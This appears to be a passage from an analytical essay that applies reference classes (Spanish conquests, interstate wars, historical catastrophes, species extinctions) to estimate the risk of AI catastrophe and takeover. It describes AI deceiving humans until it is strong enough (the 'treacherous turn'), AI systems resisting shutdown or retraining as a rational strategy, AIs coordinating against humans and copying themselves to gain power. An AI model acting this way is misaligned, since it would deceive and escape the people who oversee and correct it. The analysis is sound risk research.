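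These deaths were roughly a tenth of humanity, but they occurred over about a century. If the population had fallen at a steady rate from 60 million to 4 million over 108 years, about 13 million people would have died in the first decade. That is around 3 percent of the world's population, below the 10 percent threshold for a catastrophe, but 22 percent of the population of the Americas. The 22 percent figure seems the better guide for AI, since AI would be able to reach every continent.

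A forecaster also has to avoid counting the epidemics twice. The Spaniards gained control through their own plans, but most of the deaths came from organisms that nobody planned to spread, which the organism class already covers. Without disease, far fewer people would have died in the rival-agent class.

Even so, extinction was rare. Some smaller peoples, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, disappeared, but millions of descendants of the Aztecs and Incas are alive today. The conquerors had good reason to want survivors because they needed workers for their mines and farms.

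### Scoring the expeditions

The party that corresponds to AI is the Spanish expedition, without its native allies.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish expeditions | yes | yes | in part | yes |

Cortés is an unusually clear example of autonomy, since he defied his superior's orders and recruited the soldiers who came to arrest him. He was also goal-directed. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, he came back with ships.

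Replication is rated only "in part" because the expeditions grew by recruiting allies and reinforcements. Recruits have their own aims, and some of Cortés's changed sides. An AI system that could copy itself might grow without having to persuade anyone to join it.

Pizarro's promise of peace worked because he foresaw how Atahualpa would respond. Some AI researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for similar deception by a machine, which would cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. The Incas also adapted, and in 1536 they trapped Spanish cavalry in mountain gorges and rolled boulders down on them.

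## Wars between states

States usually know their rivals far better than the Aztecs knew the Spaniards, and they are often more evenly matched. Historians have also recorded wars between states more completely than the voyages of minor conquistadors, so wars between states have the best statistics in the rival-agent class. Political scientists have a theory of why states fight when both would do better to settle, and two recent papers apply it to AI systems and humans.

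### How often wars begin, and how deadly they get

The Correlates of War project lists the wars between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed 95 of them in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). They began between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.9 years on average, and their timing fits a constant rate.

The severity of wars has a heavy tail, much like the cost of nuclear accidents. Among the larger wars, the tail exponent is about 0.53, so a war with ten times as many battle deaths is only about 3.4 times rarer. The Second World War is the largest in the list, with around 17 million battle deaths.

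No war in the list killed a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster again has to extend the curve. A war with 800 million battle deaths would be 48 times as severe as the Second World War and, at that exponent, about eight times rarer. If a war the size of the Second World War happens once in 181 years, a catastrophic one would happen about every 1,400 years. But the Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of humanity if civilians are included, so a forecaster who works with shares of the population needs a war only about three times as deadly, which implies one every 340 years. Both rates are higher than the one in 3,000 per year for epidemics, and both assume that the curve continues beyond the data. They also rest mostly on wars fought before nuclear weapons existed.

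Great powers have fought each other much less since 1945, but Clauset found that this could still be chance. The relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to differ statistically from the earlier record. Longer records weakly suggest a decline. A reader commenting on *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the share of humanity killed in conflicts each year roughly halved per century between 1400 and 2000. But the date explained only 8 percent of the variation, so knowing the year helps little in predicting that share.

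### Dead states and rising powers

*State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of roughly 200 states that have existed since 1816, 66 died, about 50 of them by violence. Violent deaths became very rare after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States helped to enforce. States that lay between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first.

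State death is more like an AI takeover than an AI catastrophe. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but most of their people survived, and the three countries regained independence in 1991.

The political scientist Graham Allison found a much higher rate of war in *Destined for War* (2017), the book that made the "Thucydides Trap" famous. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison found 16 similar cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

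| What the forecaster counts | Cases | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1823 to 2003 (Clauset) | 181 | 95 wars began | one per 1.9 years |
| States since 1816 (Fazal) | about 200 | 66 died | about a third |
| The same states, violent deaths only (Fazal) | about 200 | about 50 died | about a quarter |
| Rising and ruling powers since about 1500 (Allison) | 16 | 12 wars | 75% |
| The same, since 1945 (Allison) | 2 | no wars | 0% |

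The 75 percent depends heavily on which cases Allison chose and how he divided them. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it isn't clear what a case is. Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought that empire in 1914, which could count as one case or two. Some of the 16 fit the description badly. Allison includes Japan and the United States in 1941, but the American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and Japan had no prospect of overtaking it. Historians are also more likely to remember a rivalry that ended in war, so peaceful transitions may be missing from the list, just as failed introductions are missing from the records of alien species.

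Even a perfect list of cases would give only the chance of a war, and most wars kill a tiny share of humanity. A forecaster who applies the 75 percent figure to an AI catastrophe is using the frequency of war to estimate the chance of a much deadlier event.

### Why rivals fight when both would rather settle

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders would ever choose war, which destroys things that the two sides could have divided.

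Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 to the war's damage, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

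Bargaining can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.55. A won't accept less than 0.7, and B won't give up more than 0.65, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates exceeds their combined losses from war. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to bluff. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

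A second problem arises even if both sides know everything. Suppose that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.95, and that most of the prize's value lies in the years after that. Once A is stronger, it will accept nothing below 0.85, which is 0.95 minus its 0.1 cost of war, so B will get at most 0.15. B can expect 0.3 if it fights now. A would gladly promise B a better share, but nobody can make A keep that promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem. In general, B does better to fight now if A's chance will rise by more than the joint cost of war, and here the rise is 0.35 and the cost 0.2. A smaller rise may also lead to war if B expects A to demand more than the least it would accept.

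The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the shift is slow, A can let B have a larger share while B is still strong, and B may then prefer peace even though it ends up with little. The rising side can therefore gain nearly everything without a war if power shifts gradually.

### A war between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AI. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about our responses and have roughly human-level abilities. He does not estimate a percentage, but thinks there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally.

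He expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win. States can count each other's tanks and study earlier wars, but nobody knows how to turn an AI benchmark score into a chance of victory. AI systems would be immune to biological weapons and would fight mostly over computers and networks, where there is little military history. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put humans' chance of winning near 1 and see nothing to negotiate.

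Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, as Goldstein recognises, because both sides could be uncertain in the same way. His argument depends on the two sides reaching different estimates, which he expects because they may analyse evidence differently. That is plausible, but people and AI systems could also run the same war games and learn from the same results.

Goldstein's argument about shifting power seems stronger. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may come to improve themselves. States have gone to war over much smaller changes. His examples include Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, the year Russia completed the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

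Compromise is hard when the bargain itself would shift the balance of power. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would have less power in every later negotiation, as would people who let AI systems improve themselves. Israel faced a similar difficulty over the Golan Heights, since whoever held the high ground would also have the military advantage.

Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit. Opposing armies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, without any formal agreement. They can do this partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be in our cities. He suggests making the two sides' positions more similar, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

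Unlike a declining state, humans are building their own rival. Sparta could not control how fast Athens grew, but companies and governments can decide how much computing power to use for the next AI system. Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to cap the growth of AI abilities. But the companies and states that would have to agree on a cap are also rivals, and each may fear that the others will break it.

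Another objection is that the comparison with states overstates human power. A reader of the LessWrong post that introduced the paper, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, wrote that AI doom would be more like a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate, and that working out how ants might bargain with humans is a small part of the ants' problem. Goldstein himself excludes this case, because a much stronger side can fight at almost no cost. An AI system with a 0.99 chance of winning and no costs of fighting would accept no less than 0.99 of the prize. People could avoid a war on those terms only by giving up control of nearly everything.

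### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies already have. The paper starts from a game in which humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack or ignore the other.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
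| Humans ignore | humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates it, because an AI system is its developer's property. The developer gains by deleting or retraining a system with the wrong goals, and the system, expecting this, gains by resisting. An attack in this game can be any attempt to disable the other side permanently, including a shutdown.

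Punishment doesn't help, since the AI system already expects the worst. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because each side could gain by breaking the arrangement, and the AI system has reason to doubt that people would honour the right as the system grew more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce each small deal, although they could never enforce a promise not to overthrow the courts. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each side's total exceeds the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

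That calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more deals, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal is worth 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 300. The total passes 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal. The proposal could still work, because billions of deals might take place every year, but peace would depend on how much trade is worth per year compared with the spoils of an attack, as well as on patience.

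War is also still a stable outcome once trade is possible, because a side that expects the other to attack does best by attacking first. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to trade too. If it is worth 14,000, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein accept that trust matters, and they argue that granting the rights would be a way for people to show that they intend to cooperate.

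In Fearon's terms, trade makes war more expensive. In the earlier example, B fought because A's chance of winning was going to rise by 0.35 while the joint cost was 0.2. If each side would also lose trade worth 0.1, the joint cost rises to 0.4 and B can do better by waiting. Trade no longer prevents this war if A will later stop needing it. A would then hold out for 0.85 again, leaving B with 0.15, whereas B could get 0.2 by fighting at once, even without the trade.

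So the proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might for a long time, even if AI systems become better at every task, because an AI system with limited time would gain by leaving its least valuable work to people. They concede that this argument fails if people consume some scarce input, such as energy, that AI systems could use better.

The historical evidence mostly links trade to peace, but it is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. But Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914.

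Critics could also object that the rights would make AI systems richer and thus more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen if a system used its wealth to become so strong that it neither feared nor needed people. They would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, and they suggest an emergency mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced chips. They conclude that, where the rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This follows from their model because, in it, conflict is practically certain without the rights. Someone who thinks developers could keep control of such systems for decades would disagree.

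### Would AI systems form one side?

Both papers mostly treat AI systems as a single party. Salib and Goldstein defend this for the first human-level system because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one if they could coordinate. Goldstein also imagines different systems slowly building a government, first by organising strikes, then by pooling money for research and paying for their own police. He thinks they could still fight something like a civil war without a government.

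The economist Robin Hanson has long objected to treating AI systems as a single hostile "other". He expects companies to design them for roles that people now fill, and laws to restrain them as they restrain us. He adds that our descendants' values may drift as far from ours as AI systems' values would, so he sees fear of AI in particular as a kind of prejudice.

Matthew Barnett drew a further point from Hanson in a comment on an essay by Carlsmith. Intelligent people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Barnett expects the same of AI systems, so future struggles for power would divide people and machines along lines other than human versus AI. He argues that many stories of AI takeover simply assume the AIs would unite.

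Wars between states support Barnett on this point, since states seldom choose sides based on similarity. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés against their neighbours.

The essay is about Hanson's charge of prejudice. Carlsmith deals only briefly with the claim that AI systems will resemble us, but he thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would protect people if AI systems held most of the military power. He spends longer on the point about our descendants, which he finds more interesting and uncomfortable. He argues that if their values would horrify us, the natural response is to want more influence over the future. As Barnett noted, none of this answers the point about coalitions.

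Another commenter answered that Barnett's picture is reassuring if many of the AI systems reliably want what people want. If few do, the commenter added, the result could look much the same to us whether or not they unite. The history of states between two rivals supports this. Rivalry between strong states helps a weak one when one of them wants it as an ally, but in 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them despite their deep distrust of each other.

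AI systems might also find it easier than states to form alliances. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. If they could make such commitments to each other but not to us, they could solve Fearon's second problem among themselves but not with people. Goldstein proposes making cooperation among AI systems harder by building them with many different designs and giving each one ties to a human state.

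The number of sides would therefore depend partly on how many companies supply AI agents. If a few companies supply most of them, a single flaw in one model's goals could put millions of agents on the same side without any negotiation.

### Scoring the state

The party that corresponds to AI here is a rival state, especially a rising one.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
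|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | yes | yes | no | yes |

States act without anyone directing them, pursue aims over decades and plan around their opponents' likely responses. Rival states adapt to each other's strategies through arms races and alliances.

Human groups grow and split over generations, but a state at war can't copy its soldiers or generals. It has to raise, train and pay each one, and a rival can usually see the army growing. Salib and Goldstein point out that copying an AI system is as easy as copying a file, so with enough computers, the copies could outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of AI systems with only human-level ability could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. In Fearon's model, fast copying would be a large and sudden rise in A's chance of winning.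 By contrast, the trans-Siberian line took Russia more than a decade to build, and Japan could watch its progress.

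## Two calculations of AI catastrophe from several reference classes

The rates so far each come from one kind of case, such as reactors, introduced species or wars. In 2023 two forecasters combined several kinds into an estimate for AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted the deadliest events in history and asked which of their causes AI resembles. His figures add up to a 15 percent chance, over 25 years, of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, and he attributes 10 of the 15 percentage points to AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff calculated a rate for each kind of case and averaged them. His averages for human extinction through AI by 2070 run from about 0.03 to 4 percent.

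### The deadliest events on record

Steinhardt merged Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. He also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

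He then kept only the events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1 percent of humanity. Seventeen qualify, and 11 of those happened after 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. His draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. (The text of both versions has the last two numbers the other way round.)

Steinhardt extrapolated from events that kill at least 1 percent of humanity to those that kill at least 10 percent. In the list, the chance of an event that kills at least a share *r* of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, so an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. This puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent at 0.2 percent a year, or one every 500 years, and at about 5 percent over the next 25 years. Extending Clauset's data on wars in the same way gave one every 340 to 1,400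 years.

Steinhardt's 0.2 percent a year is an extrapolation, since no event after 1500 came close to the 10 percent threshold. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1 percent of humanity. The 1/*r* pattern also fits these later events poorly. If it held, about half of the 11 would have killed 2 percent or more, but only two did. Under the pattern, the chance of so few is about 3 percent. The pattern looks better when two much older plagues are included. The Plague of Justinian killed about 15 percent of humanity in the sixth century, and the Black Death killed about 27 percent in the fourteenth. Counting those two events over 2,000 years gives 0.1 percent a year, half of Steinhardt's rate.

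The ten-year limit also excludes slower disasters. The Mongol conquests killed perhaps 9 percent of humanity, but over two centuries. The European colonisation of the Americas was also too slow to count. Such death tolls are uncertain, and for the Americas the draft gives 26 million, whereas Koch and colleagues estimated 56 million by 1600.

Steinhardt raises the question of whether to measure the rate of catastrophes per year. World output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as between the year 0 and 1900, so a forecaster could count events per doubling instead. Of the 16 events on his strict list since the year 0, 12 began before 1900 and four after. The rate since 1900 is five times the earlier rate per year, but only a third of it per doubling. The count rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer, so part of the yearly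 increase comes from better records. If AI made economies grow much faster, the two units would give very different forecasts for the same decade.

No event has qualified since 1945, though the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 came very close. Steinhardt thinks better food production has probably reduced famines permanently, but he is less confident that the decline in wars will last. At a rate of 2 percent a year, there was about a one-in-five chance that no such event would happen between 1945 and 2023, so the lull doesn't prove that the rate has fallen.

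### From events to drivers

A list of past catastrophes can't include AI, so Steinhardt looked for what the causes of those catastrophes had in common. To do damage across the world, a cause must either start large, like a drought over half a continent, or have a way to grow. He found that pathogens and invasive species grow by copying themselves, and groups of people grow by coordinating to take land, resources or power. He calls these causes drivers. Extinctions of other species helped him identify the drivers, but he didn't use them to calculate his 5 percent estimate.

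He counts the record of new technology as a reason to lower his estimate for AI, because none of the many things people have invented has directly caused an event on his list. He raises the estimate again because AI has properties of the other drivers, which almost no earlier technology had. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and people have had no chance to adapt to it. Humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, whereas developers might train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size. AI could also put many people out of work and so cause political unrest, which has preceded several of the worst famines and wars.

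Technology appears to have caused none of the catastrophes on Steinhardt's list partly because of how he classified them. He lists the Second World War as a war, although bombers and tanks did much of the killing, and smallpox as an epidemic, although ships took it to Mexico. The record therefore shows only that no machine has killed 1 percent of humanity without an army or a pathogen. That still supports his argument, because he worries that AI itself might act like an army or a pathogen.

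A more serious problem is that six of the 11 events since 1500 were famines, which don't replicate or coordinate. The other five were epidemics and wars, which account for about 2.3 of Steinhardt's 5 points. If AI added as much risk as all epidemics and wars together, it would add 2.3 points. He expects it to add 10, which would make AI twice as dangerous per year as all the older causes combined.

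He wrote that he would justify the 10 points in his next post, so this post supports them only with the list of drivers. His earlier post, *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, describes how a system might seek power to achieve its goals and spread copies of itself like a virus. This explains why he expects AI to add risk, but not how much. The figure may still be right, because something that combined the strengths of an epidemic and an army could be worse than either. But only 5 of the 15 points come from his base rate, and the other 10 are his own judgement.

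### Nine inventions and no extinction

Freitas-Groff faced a harder problem with inventions, because he wanted to estimate the chance of human extinction and no invention has ever caused it. Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions gives a rate of zero, which is too confident an estimate from a short record. Statisticians avoid this by starting with a probability distribution over the unknown rate and updating it with each case.

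He started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing else is known. If *p* is the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, the prior gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2). Statisticians call this a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. The chance of seeing *n* harmless inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and multiplying the prior by it gives a Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5) distribution. The mean of any Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the estimate is

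0.5 / (0.5 + *n* + 0.5) = 1 / (2 + 2*n*).

Before any inventions, the estimate is 50 percent. After nine harmless ones, it is 1/20, or 5 percent.

How many inventions to count is a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing a disaster on the scale of extinction. Grouping them into distinct categories gave him the 5 percent, while counting each invention separately gave 0.6 percent, which corresponds to about 81 inventions. He also estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction threats and applied that share to the past. This gave 6.3 percent, or about seven inventions.

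With so few cases, the prior matters as much as the record. Under a uniform prior, which gives every value of *p* the same weight, nine harmless inventions lead to an estimate of 9 percent. Under a prior with a mean of 1 percent that counts for as much as one observation, the estimate is 0.1 percent. The record alone rules out only very high rates. If the true rate were 40 percent, nine harmless inventions in a row would happen just 1 percent of the time.

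Freitas-Groff considers the 5 percent too high because it ignores how long humans have survived. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and the same formula applied to 2,000 centuries without extinction gives an estimate of 0.025 percent per century. But nearly all those centuries passed without any dangerous technology, so this figure is a better guide to the risk from asteroids and volcanoes than to the risk from AI.

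Counting harmless cases also raises the problem of the surviving planets again, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone. Several authors think this "anthropic shadow" makes the past look safer than it was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not bias estimates. If that is correct, a forecaster can use the record of harmless inventions without correcting for this effect.

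The formula treats advanced AI as one more invention. Freitas-Groff also considered treating each new AI system as a separate trial. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be 63 percent. When he counted companies, patents or publications as separate systems, his estimates rose to roughly 10 to 100 times their earlier values. He calls the assumption of independence unrealistic. Systems that share a design tend to fail or behave well together, so 1,000 of them are more like a few trials.

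### Dividing by eight apes or 450 primates

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those before it. He starts from the extinction of half of all large mammal species after humans spread. Used directly, that rate implies a 50 percent chance that a newcomer wipes out any given species.

He then points out that humans are only one of several intelligent species. There are eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 50/8 = 6.25 percent. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, the figure is 0.11 percent. Two thirds of genera died out, so counting genera instead of species gives 67 percent for humans alone, 17 percent averaged over the four genera of great ape, and 0.9 percent averaged over the 72 genera of primate.

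The three estimates measure different things. The 50 percent figure describes what happened when a species arrived that was far better at planning and cooperating than anything the animals had met. The 0.11 percent figure describes what happens on average when a new primate appears, and most new primates are not much more intelligent than their relatives. A forecaster who expects AI to exceed us as far as we exceed other animals should not divide by 450, while one who expects it to be only slightly more capable than people has more reason to. Forecasters disagree about how far AI will exceed us, so the division doesn't settle much. Freitas-Groff suspects that the species figures are, if anything, too low, because an AI system could be very intelligent in absolute terms as well as relative to us. But he adds that they could be too high because people get to design the system.

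Humans also took tens of thousands of years to cause these extinctions, whereas he is estimating the risk for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a species, which makes the fifty-year risk from the human cases practically zero. He gives the other half to the assumption that AI's speed depends on how much computation it does, in which case it would go through the equivalent of all of human prehistory within fifty years.

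### The weaker classes and the choice of average

Freitas-Groff summarised each class with two kinds of average. These are his results for the chance of extinction within fifty years.

| Class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | species that died out after a newcomer arrived | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | harmless inventions, with the Jeffreys prior | 3.9% | 2.8% |
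| Product defects | recalls of cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents so far | deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | asteroids, supernovae, engineered disease and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

He puts little trust in two of these. Makers recalled 58.5 percent of car models within fifty years of production, but a recall is far less serious than extinction. At most a few dozen of the incidents in the AI database he used had killed anyone, and none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test.

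The known threats are more useful. He includes them because extinction requires almost everybody to die at around the same time, and the low risks from asteroids and pandemics show how hard that is. He expects these rates to be too low for AI, because something that is trying to kill every last person is more likely to succeed than an accident.

The ranking of the top two classes depends on which average one uses. Species come first by arithmetic mean, at 6.7 percent against 3.9, but inventions come first by geometric mean, at 2.8 percent against 0.5. (The detailed section on species has 8.2 and 0.9 percent where the summary has 6.7 and 0.5, but the ranking is the same.)

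The three species estimates of 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent have an arithmetic mean of 19 percent, mostly because of the first. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root. This gives 4 percent, because one very low estimate lowers the result as much as one very high estimate raises it. A single zero would make the result zero, so he replaces each zero with the next-lowest value. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the species result much more than the invention result, because the species estimates span several orders of magnitude and the invention estimates only one.

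Changing the weights has a smaller effect. The first row below is Freitas-Groff's own result, and the others apply different weights to the five pairs of figures above.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff's own, mostly species | 3.8% | 0.03% |
| One fifth to each class | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Half to species, the rest shared equally | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| Half to inventions, the rest shared equally | 3.1% | 0.32% |
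| Half to known threats, the rest shared equally | 1.6% | 0.01% |

Shifting weight between classes changes the arithmetic mean by a factor of at most 2.5. Switching from one average to the other, with the weights held fixed, changes the result by a factor of 10 to 150.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the raw megafauna rate is the right guide to AI. Her probability of extinction must then be at least 5 percent, however safe AI is in the other nine cases. The arithmetic mean never falls below this minimum, but the geometric mean gives about 0.0014 percent if the rest of her weight is on the known threats. A geometric mean makes sense when several people measure the same quantity and each may be wrong by some factor, since an error of ten times too high cancels one of ten times too low. But asteroids and mammoths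 are different ideas of what AI might be like, and at most one of them is close to correct.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, Bates objects to relying on means at all when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1.6 percent, but he prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Such a statement can mislead even when it is true. If there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 20 percent, the risk is probably below 3 percent, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent.

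Across all the classes and ways of combining them, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

### Takeover looks likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff draws on four reference classes to estimate a 5 to 60 percent chance that AI will control the resources that people now hold. He was surprised that this range was so much higher than his range for extinction.

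| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy, from forecasts of automation | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Share of resources held by states and companies | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Share of resources held by a new intelligent species | 6.0% | 0.014% |

He treats states and companies as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. US government spending is about 44 percent of the economy. But states and companies consist of people, who pay taxes and provide labour partly because they get something back, so it is hard to say what the organisation controls and what its members control.

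The result from the species class depends on which resource one measures. Humans use about half of all land, but humans and their livestock make up only 0.016 percent of the world's living matter.

He reports overall means of about 16 and 26 percent. The second, a geometric mean for fifty years, is hard to reconcile with his other figures. The same mean is 0.8 percent for the first ten years and 3.3 percent for all time, so the fifty-year figure should lie between them. If the four classes get equal weight, takeover is still much more likely than extinction, at about 5 percent against 0.09 percent.

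A larger problem is that most of these figures are shares, not probabilities. An estimate of 20 percent could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling everything. Freitas-Groff accepts this ambiguity and uses the figure as an estimate of the fraction of the future's value that AI would determine. Takeover, meaning control of most resources, is a narrower outcome, and a steady share of 20 percent would not count as takeover. So the range of 5 to 60 percent is a better guide to how important AI may become than to how likely people are to lose control.

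Neither forecaster used conquests as a separate class. Freitas-Groff considered the loss of indigenous cultures, citing a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out, but excluded it because much of that loss is assimilation rather than extinction. That is a good reason to exclude it from an extinction rate but a less clear one for a takeover rate, since peoples who were absorbed had usually lost control first.

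### How far the two calculations agree

Steinhardt's 10 points and Freitas-Groff's 0.03 to 4 percent are not directly comparable, because they measure different outcomes over different periods. Steinhardt's threshold for catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity. If the 1/*r* rule held all the way up to extinction, extinction would be ten times rarer than such a catastrophe, and his 10 points would become 1, which is within Freitas-Groff's range.

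But the rule can't hold that far, because it would imply that the older causes wiped out humanity once every 5,000 years on average, and we have survived for at least forty times as long. Somewhere above 10 percent, catastrophes must become much rarer than the rule predicts, probably because survivors are spread out and epidemics and wars end before they reach everyone. The organism and rival-agent classes lead to different answers about whether AI would run into the same limits, so the two calculations can't settle that question. Steinhardt's 10 points are also a personal judgement, so any agreement is weak confirmation.

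### Objections to the method

In the 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about people who choose a reference class, announce the answer and dismiss every further argument as bias. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse. He says a base rate should start the discussion, and recommends using the arguments that follow to update the odds. Suppose someone starts with a 4 percent probability of extinction, or odds of 1 to 24. She then hears an argument that she thinks is five times as likely to seem convincing if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Her odds become 5 to 24, or about 17 percent.

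This works only if the starting estimate doesn't already reflect the argument. AI's potential to outthink us is both an argument that it is dangerous and the reason for putting it in the class of new intelligent species. Someone who starts from the 6.7 percent and then multiplies the odds because AI is intelligent counts the same consideration twice. Steinhardt's method avoids this in principle, because his 5 percent doesn't take AI into account.

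Other critics say that the exercise turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that readers can see which class somebody needs to reach a high or low number. He found that only the raw megafauna figure puts the chance of extinction in the middle or upper double digits in percent. That finding depends on his list, which leaves out the other human species, for which a forecaster could defend almost any figure from 6 to 100 percent. His last reply seems the best, because two people who disagree about comparisons with mammoths and asteroids can at least go on to discuss whether AI would need us alive, which is more useful than comparing hunches.

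In a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and name the method they were using. The term had come to cover even deference to experts and plain suspicion of strange conclusions. Named this way, Steinhardt's 2 percent a year is a base rate, his step from events to drivers is an analogy, and the 10 points are a judgement. Most of Freitas-Groff's classes are analogies with numbers attached. Kahneman's textbook and Flyvbjerg's railways support only the use of base rates.

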